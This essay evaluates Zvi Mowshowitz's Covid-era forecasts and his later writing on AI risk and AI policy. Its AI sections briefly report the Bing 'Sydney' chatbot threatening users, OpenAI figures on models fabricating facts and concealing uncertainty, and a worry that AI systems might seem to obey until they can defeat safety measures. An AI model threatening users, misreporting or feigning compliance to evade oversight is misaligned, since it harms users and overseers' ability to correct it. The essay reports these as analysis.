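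*COVID-19* (2021), a post on the climate scientist Judith Curry's blog, gives a formula for this effect. If each case infects *R*₀ people at the start, and *S* is the share of people still susceptible, each case now infects *R*₀ × *S*^λ people. The simple model has λ = 1, and larger values mean more variation between people. With *R*₀ = 4, the threshold is 50% if λ = 2 and 25% if λ is about 4.8.

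A commenter, Alex Schell, doubted that the effect was so large and cited data from the 1968 flu pandemic. In the first wave, each case infected roughly 1.5 others, and about 35% of people had antibodies afterward. In the second, each case infected about 2.5 others, and 60–70% of people ended up with antibodies. With λ = 4.8, the herd immunity threshold for the second wave would have been about 17%. Epidemics overshoot their thresholds because many people are still infectious when the threshold is reached, but not by nearly that much. The simple model predicts too many infections, about 58% after the first wave and 89% after the second, including overshoot. The flu data are therefore consistent with some variation between people, but much less than Mowshowitz needed. Another reader replied that the estimates of spread were imprecise, that immunity may have faded between waves, and that people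 differ more when some of them are taking precautions.

The American winter was a more direct test. With 19.2% infected and λ = 4.8, immunity alone should have cut spread by almost two thirds, from four new infections per case to about 1.4. Precautions that prevented a third of the remaining infections would then have made the epidemic shrink, and Mowshowitz thought cloth masks alone might prevent half or more. Yet infections had stayed at about 623,000 a day since late November, according to the projection he was using. Cold weather and fatigue may explain part of this, but he had probably overrated immunity, masks or both. He also thought 19.2% was too low, and a higher figure would imply more immunity, making the lack of decline even harder to explain.

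Lewis had warned about cloth masks in April, citing a randomised trial in which health workers given cloth masks did worse than the control group. Many of the controls wore medical masks, however, so the trial could not show whether cloth masks were harmful or medical masks were helpful.

After Georgia and Texas reopened, Mowshowitz wrote that there had been no spike in cases because people weren't rushing back to gyms and tattoo parlours. Both states later had spikes, and a reader asked him to correct the post. His explanation could still be partly right. He believed that people become careful when cases rise and careless when they fall, whatever the rules are, and a surge some weeks after reopening fits that too. But he was wrong to treat a few quiet weeks as good evidence that reopening was harmless.

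### The wave predicted for spring 2021

On 24 December 2020 Mowshowitz wrote about a new variant, later named Alpha, that was spreading quickly in southern England. Early reports suggested it was about 65% more infectious. He admitted he had thought too little and too late about the original virus, and he wanted to do better this time.

He was answering, among others, an academic who had argued in a video that epidemiological data cannot prove a biological property, and that the variant might be spreading faster by luck, through a few superspreading events. Mowshowitz replied that proof was unnecessary, and that people should ask how probable the English figures would be if the variant were more infectious and how probable if it were not. Cases of the variant were doubling in a week under restrictions that were holding other strains steady. England had not relaxed its rules, and luck was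 an unlikely explanation with so many cases. If someone began with a 20% chance that a new variant was much more infectious, and thought this pattern ten times as probable if it was, the odds would rise from 1:4 to 10:4, a probability of about 71%. Waiting for a laboratory result would mean acting as if the chance were still 20% while cases kept rising.

This part of his reasoning was sound, and the variant did turn out to be more infectious. The trouble came in the next step, where small errors grow very large. Mowshowitz assumed five days between one infection and the next. If older strains are stable and the new one is 65% more infectious, its cases grow by a factor of 1.65 every five days and roughly double each week. Twenty weeks contain 28 such intervals:

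- 65% more infectious: 1.65²⁸, or about 1.2 million cases for each one at the start
- 40% more infectious: 1.40²⁸, or about 12,000
- 33% more infectious: 1.33²⁸, or about 2,900

These calculations leave out vaccination, growing immunity and changes in behaviour. Mowshowitz knew that, and thought the country could mostly cope with a strain that was 33% more infectious. If the strain was 65% more infectious, he expected a fourth wave that would peak between March and May and might overwhelm hospitals.

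He gave this a 70% chance, the same chance he gave that the English reports were largely correct. The first number should have been lower, because the wave required the reports to be right, vaccination to be too slow, and people not to become careful enough in time. If he had given the last two conditions a 65% chance of both holding, his forecast would have been about 45%.

The wave did not come. Four months later the US was recording 50,000 to 60,000 new cases a day, a fifth to a quarter of the winter level. In July 2021 Mowshowitz added a review to the top of the post. He now thought Alpha was about 40% more infectious. He had also assumed, without saying so, that the country would give about 100 million vaccine doses in 100 days, and it gave substantially more. He suspected that he had underestimated the effects of the seasons and of the public's fear of the variant. Given what he knew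 in December, he thought he should have put the chance of the wave at 40–50%. He added that even a strain 65% more infectious would have caused a smaller wave than he had predicted.

Some readers had disagreed from the start. One had given a fourth American wave roughly the lowest probability of anyone who entered a forecast there, and had offered to bet in a discussion elsewhere. Another was troubled that one of the most upvoted Covid posts on LessWrong argued for a prediction that deserved such a poor score. The votes mostly came before anyone knew the result, so they measured how persuasive and urgent the post seemed.

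The forecast could still have been useful. Mowshowitz wanted the government to speed up vaccination, give first doses to more people before second ones, and expand testing. Those steps would have been worth taking even at a 45% chance. The case for a more disruptive measure, such as another long lockdown, depends much more on whether the chance is 45% or 70%, but he opposed that anyway because he doubted it would work.

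### Keeping score

A single miss is weak evidence about calibration. A 70% forecast has a 30% chance of missing if the forecaster is calibrated, and a 50% chance if the forecaster is overconfident and such forecasts come true only half the time. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely should, after one miss, lower the probability that the forecaster is calibrated from 50% to 37.5%. It takes about twenty independent forecasts for the gap between 70% and 50% to reach twice the typical sampling error. Forecasts about one pandemic are also not independent, since a single surprise can make many of them wrong.

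Mowshowitz also made short-term predictions every week and published the results beside them. For the week before Christmas 2020, he predicted 11.5 million tests, 13.1% of them positive, and 2,850 deaths a day. He reported the results as 10.7 million, 13.7% and 2,677. His errors were fairly small, but repeating the previous week's figures would have been more accurate for the number of tests and the positive rate. One week is too little to judge his accuracy by, and because he gave no ranges, we can't tell from these predictions how well he judged his own uncertainty.

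A better test began in April 2020, when Alexander published probabilities for twenty questions, and Mowshowitz and a LessWrong user called Bucky gave their own. In *Mantic Monday*, Alexander scored all three on a scale where answering 50% to everything scores zero and perfect foresight scores about 14. Mowshowitz won with a score barely above zero, and the other two scored below zero. Unlike Bucky, he had seen Alexander's numbers before giving his own.

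Mowshowitz's score depended heavily on how Alexander ruled on vague questions. Mowshowitz had given a 95% chance that New York would still be widely considered the worst-hit American city. Alexander planned to rule against this, but changed his mind after Mowshowitz polled people. On this scale the ruling is worth 2.9 points, enough to decide whether Mowshowitz did better than giving every question 50%. Another ruling went against him. He had given only a 10% chance that the Bay Area lockdown would last until Election Day, and he lost 1.6 points because Alexander counted a partly relaxed lockdown as still in force.

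Alexander acknowledged that twenty questions could produce a winner by coincidence, but he rejected that explanation because he knew Mowshowitz to be a former trader and gambler who was good at such things. That belief may be sensible, but it rests on his existing opinion of his friend. One reader's tally of a wider set of forecasts for 2021 also put Mowshowitz ahead of Alexander. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between a probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Alexander scored 0.20, Mowshowitz 0.16 and prediction markets 0.14, though Mowshowitz disputed some of the entries. Mowshowitz seems to be a better forecaster than Alexander and roughly as good as a market, but neither comparison included the CDC.

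These lists are much better evidence than remembered successes because somebody wrote down the questions before knowing the answers. If a hundred bloggers each make five yes-or-no calls by tossing a coin, about three will get all five right, and those three will have the most readers a year later. Alexander admitted that this selection bias might have affected his trust in Mowshowitz. The same problem applies to claims within one person's work. A reader who remembers the 60,000 deaths and the parcels will judge Mowshowitz's record very differently from one who remembers herd immunity and the spring wave.

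### Amateurs and the textbook

Lewis's complaint, made on a podcast released on 17 April 2020, was about effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and overlaps heavily with the rationalists. He granted that many of its members had recognised the danger early, but said that people who knew the subject found much of the discussion infuriating.

Lewis gave the example of estimating how deadly the virus was. Dividing deaths by known cases gives too low a figure early on, because some of the patients still in hospital will die (epidemiologists call this right censoring). It can also give too high a figure, because mild cases go uncounted. Several amateurs had worked this out for themselves, and Lewis said they could have found it in most textbooks. Some then suggested that the British government's advisers didn't understand it, but Lewis had read the advisers'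 published papers and thought they were weeks ahead of the amateurs. He compared amateurs who were right about policy for poor reasons to a stopped clock.

His criticism of Mowshowitz applies quite well to the herd immunity claim. Mowshowitz attacked experts for ignoring differences between people, and a commenter told him that leading modellers such as Neil Ferguson and Marc Lipsitch already knew about these differences. The criticism applies less well to the 60,000 deaths, because Mowshowitz had read the technical document and identified the assumption that failed.

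The best reply came years later from a reader who had been confident, just before Britain changed course in March 2020, that its policy was wrong. This reader had followed outbreaks around the world every day, compared their death rates with a rough adjustment for age, and noticed that South Korea tested too widely to be missing vast numbers of mild cases. This was ordinary reasoning from public data, and it could be sound whether or not it was already in a textbook. Good advisers also don't guarantee good policy. According to the reader, politicians asked the advisers only about options they already considered feasible, which for a long time didn't include a lockdown. The reader also admitted to once suspecting the government's experts of a specific blunder on very little evidence, which is just what Lewis had complained about.

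Lewis replied in the same discussion that his views had changed little, but he was unsure Covid made a good case for modesty. He remembered "egregious misses" by public health officials, and guessed that the amateurs had corrected their early mistakes about transmission sooner than the officials did, though some amateurs had sterilised groceries and put copper tape on buildings. He thought people could support either side of the argument by choosing which episodes to count.

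### Experts and laypeople compared

Recchia and colleagues avoided that problem by asking everyone the same questions in advance. In April 2020 they surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public. The experts were mainly statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists, recruited through social media. Each person made four predictions for the end of the year, each with a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. A calibrated person's ranges should contain three of the four answers on average. The public's results appear below for the whole group and for the quarter who did best on a numeracy test.

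| | Experts | Numerate public | Whole public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths (median guess) | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| UK infections (median guess) | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 | about 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 UK infections (median guess) | 9.5 | 30 | 40 | 11.8 |
| Answers inside own ranges, out of 4 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 3 if calibrated |

The experts were too optimistic and too confident, and the public was worse on both counts. Being good with numbers helped only a little. This is strong evidence against telling people in general to trust their own judgment over the experts', as long as they can find out what the experts really think. But the survey had only four related questions, and its experts answered without preparation, so it does not measure how accurate the official advisers or the agencies' public statements were.

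It also doesn't measure how well people who forecast regularly, as Mowshowitz does, perform. In May 2020 disease-modelling specialists expected a median of 256,000 American deaths by the end of the year, while users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected 197,000. The specialists were closer, though both groups' 80% ranges contained the result. But Recchia and colleagues also cite evidence that practised amateurs on Metaculus beat the specialists on several other Covid questions.

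Studies comparing human forecasts with models found a similar split. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine reports that 93 people predicted British cases and deaths over 13 weeks in a public contest it ran in 2021. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarises that contest and an earlier one covering Germany and Poland. In both, the combined human forecast tended to beat the models on cases but did worse than a combination of models on deaths. Deaths follow from infections that have already happened, so they are easier to predict with a formula, while future cases depend more on what people do next. Experts may have less of an advantage in predicting behaviour. UCLA Anderson Review's *Experts Struggle to Accurately Forecast Societal Change* reports that social scientists predicted the pandemic's effects on society little better than laypeople.

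## Applying the Covid lesson to AI risk

Health departments counted Covid cases and deaths, so Mowshowitz could publish a forecast one week and check it the next. When he turned to artificial intelligence in February 2023, he kept the weekly post but had no similar count to check his forecasts against. Nobody could check the forecast that mattered most to him, that AI might kill everyone, before it was too late to act.

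### From Covid to AI

Microsoft's new Bing chatbot prompted Mowshowitz to start writing weekly posts about AI. Users were posting conversations in which the chatbot, also called Sydney, threatened them or declared its love. In *Covid 2/16/23* (2023), Mowshowitz wrote that his open tabs were all about Bing and that he had half-joked about having to write weekly AI posts. His readers took the joke seriously and liked the idea. The following week he published *AI #1*, in which he set out to cover AI with "similar methods" to those he had used for Covid.

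Mowshowitz kept much of his Covid method when he wrote about AI. He still collected the week's events and other people's reactions, quoted them at length and gave his verdict. Nathan Labenz, introducing him on The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, described this as a niche he had filled "first with COVID and now with AI". But he dropped the weekly scoring of his own predictions. In *Covid 1/6/22* (2022), he compared his forecast of 3.5 million cases with the actual 3.57 million, and his forecast of 10,800 deaths with the actual 8,814, which he called a big miss. *AI #155*, from February 2026, covers many topics, including Super Bowl adverts, job losses and chip exports, but has no list of the previous week's predictions.

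At the start of his AI series, Mowshowitz deferred to the pseudonymous writer Gwern on why Microsoft's Sydney chatbot had gone wrong. He said Gwern was better suited to answer, and put most of his probability on Gwern's explanation that Microsoft had rushed Sydney out with few safeguards and that its live web searches were feeding it strange material. A reader later complained that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI, which supplied the underlying model, had ever explained what happened, so it is not known whether Gwern was right.

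Mowshowitz trusted his own judgment on share prices. Google's shares had fallen about 10% after a demonstration that contained an error, while Microsoft's demonstration contained worse ones, and he told his readers that they had a large informational advantage over the investors who set these prices. Yudkowsky had opened his 2017 book with Microsoft's share price as an example of something nobody should expect to predict. Mowshowitz, who owned shares in both companies, admitted that he couldn't do much about the mispricing because the tax on selling would cost him more than he gained. A reader replied that chatbots make each search more expensive and threaten Google's advertising, so the fall may have been justified.

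### The comparison with February 2020

Mowshowitz's explicit link between Covid and AI is mostly about method, though a reader can easily infer more. When the White House began to consider vetting AI models in May 2026, he wrote in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that with an exponential "your choices are too early or too late". The remark fits the early weeks of 2020 well, but he was writing about regulation and didn't mention Covid.

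Other people draw the parallel explicitly. *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* argues that a timely response to Covid meant acting before there was a consensus, which looked like an overreaction. It predicts the same for AI, because people may keep dismissing each advance as not real AI. One counterargument is that most institutions took about two months to react to Covid, which was too slow for a virus but might be fast enough for a technology that develops over years.

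The best-known version came from Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company HyperWrite. His February 2026 essay likened the moment to February 2020 and drew over 75 million views within days, according to *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* (2026). John Coogan, who co-hosts the technology show TBPN, objected to the comparison in *AI Is Not Covid*. He argued that Covid threatened everyone at once, while AI will affect one industry after another, according to TBPN Digest's *Is something big happening?* (2026). In *Something big is happening in AI*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) accepted that AI now does long and complex tasks very quickly, but called Shumer's conclusions irresponsible.

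In one sentence in *AI #155*, Mowshowitz described the essay as a basic piece for ordinary readers about AI taking their jobs, written in the style of "Twitter slop". He did not mention the Covid comparison. The objections to Shumer do little to weaken Mowshowitz's position, because they concern how fast AI will take jobs, while his main fear is that people will lose control of the future altogether.

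Another weakness of the analogy does apply to Mowshowitz. Epidemics grow exponentially only until the virus runs short of people to infect, and the Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses them as its classic example of a curve that flattens. Mowshowitz's forecast of a spring wave in 2021 was wrong partly because he assumed a growth rate would hold for months. AI progress will also flatten at some point, but epidemic curves give no evidence of whether that will happen before or after AI becomes dangerous.

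The analogy also lends credibility, since people who recognized the threat of Covid early seem to deserve a hearing on AI. *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early?* disputes that they were early. Shops in several North American cities had sold out of masks in January 2020 before the first relevant post appeared on LessWrong, and that post was cautious and recommended vitamins. Mowshowitz published nothing on Covid until March, so his Covid record is evidence about his analysis more than his foresight.

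### Forecasts that nobody can score

Some forecasts about AI do get tested. The evaluator METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 14.5 hours. In *AI #157*, Mowshowitz warned that the figure was very noisy but thought the doubling time was now three to four months at most. He also thought the result had mostly invalidated AI timelines researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast that models would reach 24 hours only at the end of the year.

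Even a good record on such questions would be only weak evidence of good judgment about whether AI will kill people. In *AI #1*, Mowshowitz worried that AI systems would appear to do what people asked, and everything would seem fine, until they became capable enough for the remaining safety plans to stop working. A quiet year would therefore be likely whether or not a catastrophe is coming. Suppose the chance of a quiet year is 95% if he is right and 99% if he is wrong. The likelihood ratio is then 0.96, and someone who began with a 20% probability of catastrophe would still be at about 14% after ten quiet years, a much smaller change than a few weeks of bad Covid forecasts would have caused.

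Sydney was a partial exception, because it misbehaved in public while it was still weak. Mowshowitz thought this might be useful, since it frightened people early. The episode is also some evidence against the idea that problems will stay hidden until it is too late.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. There are no comparable past events to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, so forecasters have only their personal judgment to rely on. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be a "normal technology", whose effects arrive slowly as people and firms adapt to it.

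Mowshowitz rejected that way of thinking in a passing comment on Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had said that predictions about jobs are hard. He said Clark was assuming that one can only predict by extending past trends. If capabilities don't stall, he argued, past trends are a poor guide and this time will be different. This is a fair answer to somebody who confidently expects normality. But if past trends are a poor guide, confident pessimists can't rely on them either and need some other argument.

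### Experts who disagree with each other

People who deferred to epidemiologists in 2020 could at least rely on textbook knowledge. Epidemiologists agreed on how epidemics grow and how to estimate a fatality rate, even when their forecasts differed. On extreme risks from AI, the most eminent researchers contradict each other. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wrote in 2023 that the problem of making AI safe had been "ridiculously overblown". Yoshua Bengio, who shared the same award, thinks the danger is grave and leads an international report on it.

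Lewis's version of modesty still gives an answer here, but an imprecise one. If two equally qualified experts put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and 50%, the simple average is 25.5%. Averaging their odds geometrically, another common method, gives about 9%. A modest person would be worried by either number. Deference therefore supports Mowshowitz's concern more than it supports ignoring him, though it doesn't support his certainty about particular points.

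A consensus report avoids the choice by leaving things out. In *AI #155* Mowshowitz noted that the economist Daron Acemoglu, a sceptic about AI's effects, was recommending Bengio's report. He saw this as both an advantage, because such people will share the report, and a drawback, because its writers will leave out anything Acemoglu would refuse to share.

Tyler Cowen, who had worked with Hanson on disagreement, complained on the podcast EconTalk that in twenty years of serious discussion nobody had produced a model of how AI would destroy humanity. *A basic economics-style model of AI existential risk* quotes him inviting people worried about AI to publish their models so that others could see the assumptions. His demand is reasonable, because people can challenge an assumption once it is written down. For example, Mowshowitz had found the fault in the forecast of 60,000 Covid deaths by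 reading how its makers had built it.

One reader of *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* thought Cowen was wrong to demand a model. The reader argued that nobody ten million years ago could have built a model and tested it on data to show that the descendants of chimpanzees would threaten the descendants of ground sloths. Chimpanzees and sloths lived on different continents, and a sloth could crush a chimpanzee in a fight. The danger came from the later invention of weapons, which nobody could have predicted from trends. Mowshowitz wrote his own reply to Cowen in 2023. A reader of *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* commented that calling the danger unlikely or unknown does not answer the argument for it.

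Economists have since built formal models of a narrower question, how much a country should spend on reducing the danger. *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk* finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases it considers, even if future generations are given no weight. This partly meets Cowen's demand, but the calculation assumes a level of risk, and Cowen and Mowshowitz disagree about how high the risk is.

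### Companies as the best-informed source

An AI company has a commercial interest in how dangerous people think its models are, while the CDC had no such interest in how bad people thought Covid was. The company may exaggerate the dangers to make its models sound powerful, or play them down to avoid regulation, so a reader who knows about this interest still doesn't know which way to correct for it.

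Mowshowitz applies bounded distrust to these companies. When OpenAI reported that its models had fabricated facts in 0.5% of real conversations and concealed uncertainty in 0.4%, he took the figures more or less at face value. A company has little reason to invent its own faults. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also predicted a "gentle singularity", meaning that superhuman AI would arrive without much upheaval, and Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #155* that Altman knew this was false and was lying.

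That is a claim about Altman's private beliefs, and Mowshowitz seems to have inferred it largely from how implausible he found the prediction. His posts about Covid officials had the same fault. He can reject a forecast without knowing whether the forecaster believes it, and readers learn little about AI from the accusation.

Mowshowitz's distrust extends to people with nothing to sell. 80,000 Hours is a careers charity that shares many of his worries, but in its interview *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, he told his hosts he felt very strongly that their guidance on working at AI laboratories was wrong.

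### An executive order against licensing

In June 2026 Mowshowitz read President Trump's executive order on AI, signed on 2 June, much as he had read the account of the Covid model in 2020. The order's third section directed agencies to devise a classified test of hacking ability to determine which models the order covered. It also directed them to devise a voluntary scheme under which companies would give the government early access to those models for up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes the clause stating that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". David Sacks, who had led the administration's AI policy, told journalists that the order expressly forbade a licensing regime.

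Mowshowitz concluded in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier* that every leading laboratory would join the testing program. A company could refuse, but the President has many ways to hurt a company that tells him no. Mowshowitz also noticed that the order's 30-day period runs until release to "other trusted partners", not until release to the public, so the government could shut out independent testers and other companies' security teams during that time.

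His other argument was weaker. He wrote that there is no reason to forbid a licensing regime so explicitly unless you are creating one. But weeks earlier Kevin Hassett, the President's economic adviser, had said that AI models should be released once proven safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Officials who wanted to calm the alarm this caused would have written the same clause whether or not they meant it, so the clause is poor evidence either way.

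Events soon supported his conclusion. By July the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cited models that companies had withheld from the market after an evaluation and then released again. OpenAI had delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly because the White House asked it to. The institute complained that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

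But the order may not have caused this. Before Trump signed it, the White House had already stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, a model Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. One of Mowshowitz's readers thought the order only made public what was already happening in private. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, agreed with Mowshowitz that the order prepared the way for licensing, while Neil Chilson thought it properly ruled licensing out. As with the 60,000 deaths, Mowshowitz picked the better side in a dispute between informed people.

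### The FDA and an FDA for AI

Mowshowitz has said for years that the FDA must be destroyed, yet he accepted an order that he thought would create something similar for AI. He preferred it to nothing but warned of a substantial chance that he would regret it.

Mowshowitz had given his reasons in May. He accepted the usual objections that requiring permission before release delays the benefits and that well-connected companies learn to exploit the process. He thought the requirement was justified despite these drawbacks, but only for the most capable models of the leading laboratories, and under formal rules that officials would find hard to abuse. He wanted a civilian testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to run the scheme, and he said that its existing tests had not noticeably slowed releases. He also thought that the government would eventually intervene regardless of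 what anyone wanted, and that if officials had not made rules in advance, they would improvise worse ones in a crisis.

A reader of *AI #1* had used the Covid lesson to argue against Mowshowitz. The reader argued that regulators let people die by approving vaccines slowly, and that anyone who delays AI does the same on a larger scale, because advanced AI could cure ageing. Another reader replied that whether to delay AI depends on how likely it is to escape control. Preparing for a pandemic before 2019 would also have had definite costs and uncertain benefits, but it would have been worth doing.

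The two disagree about whether delaying AI would save lives on balance. Let *m* be the share of people who die in a normal year, *p* the chance that AI kills everyone, and *d* the amount by which a year's delay lowers that chance. Assume that AI ends all other deaths if it goes well, which favors the first reader's view. A year's delay then saves more of the people now alive than no delay if *d* is greater than roughly *m*(1 − *p*). With *m* at 0.8% and *p* at 10%, the delay has to lower the risk by about 0.7 percentage points. Delaying a vaccine has no comparable benefit, since a bad vaccine can't kill everyone and a regulator can withdraw it. Mowshowitz can therefore oppose the FDA and support some control of AI without contradicting himself, provided the extra time makes AI safer.

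He may still underrate caution in medicine. When Denmark and other European countries suspended the AstraZeneca Covid vaccine over reports of blood clots, he called them ludicrously stupid. Scientists later accepted that the vaccine causes clots in rare cases, and Denmark had calculated that it could manage with its other vaccines.

Opponents of vetting make a complaint that Mowshowitz might once have made himself. AEI's *White House AI vetting proposal is bad policy* objects that AI models are not drugs, and the Wall Street Journal's James Freeman warned that regulators would interfere and do damage. Mowshowitz dismissed Freeman's warning as one that would rule out any government action on AI. Yet he describes officials as acting from habit and to avoid blame, which gives good reason to expect what Freeman feared, and he conceded in May that by default the government would not do the job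 well. He accepts badly run controls because he thinks the danger is very large, though he has no way to score that forecast.
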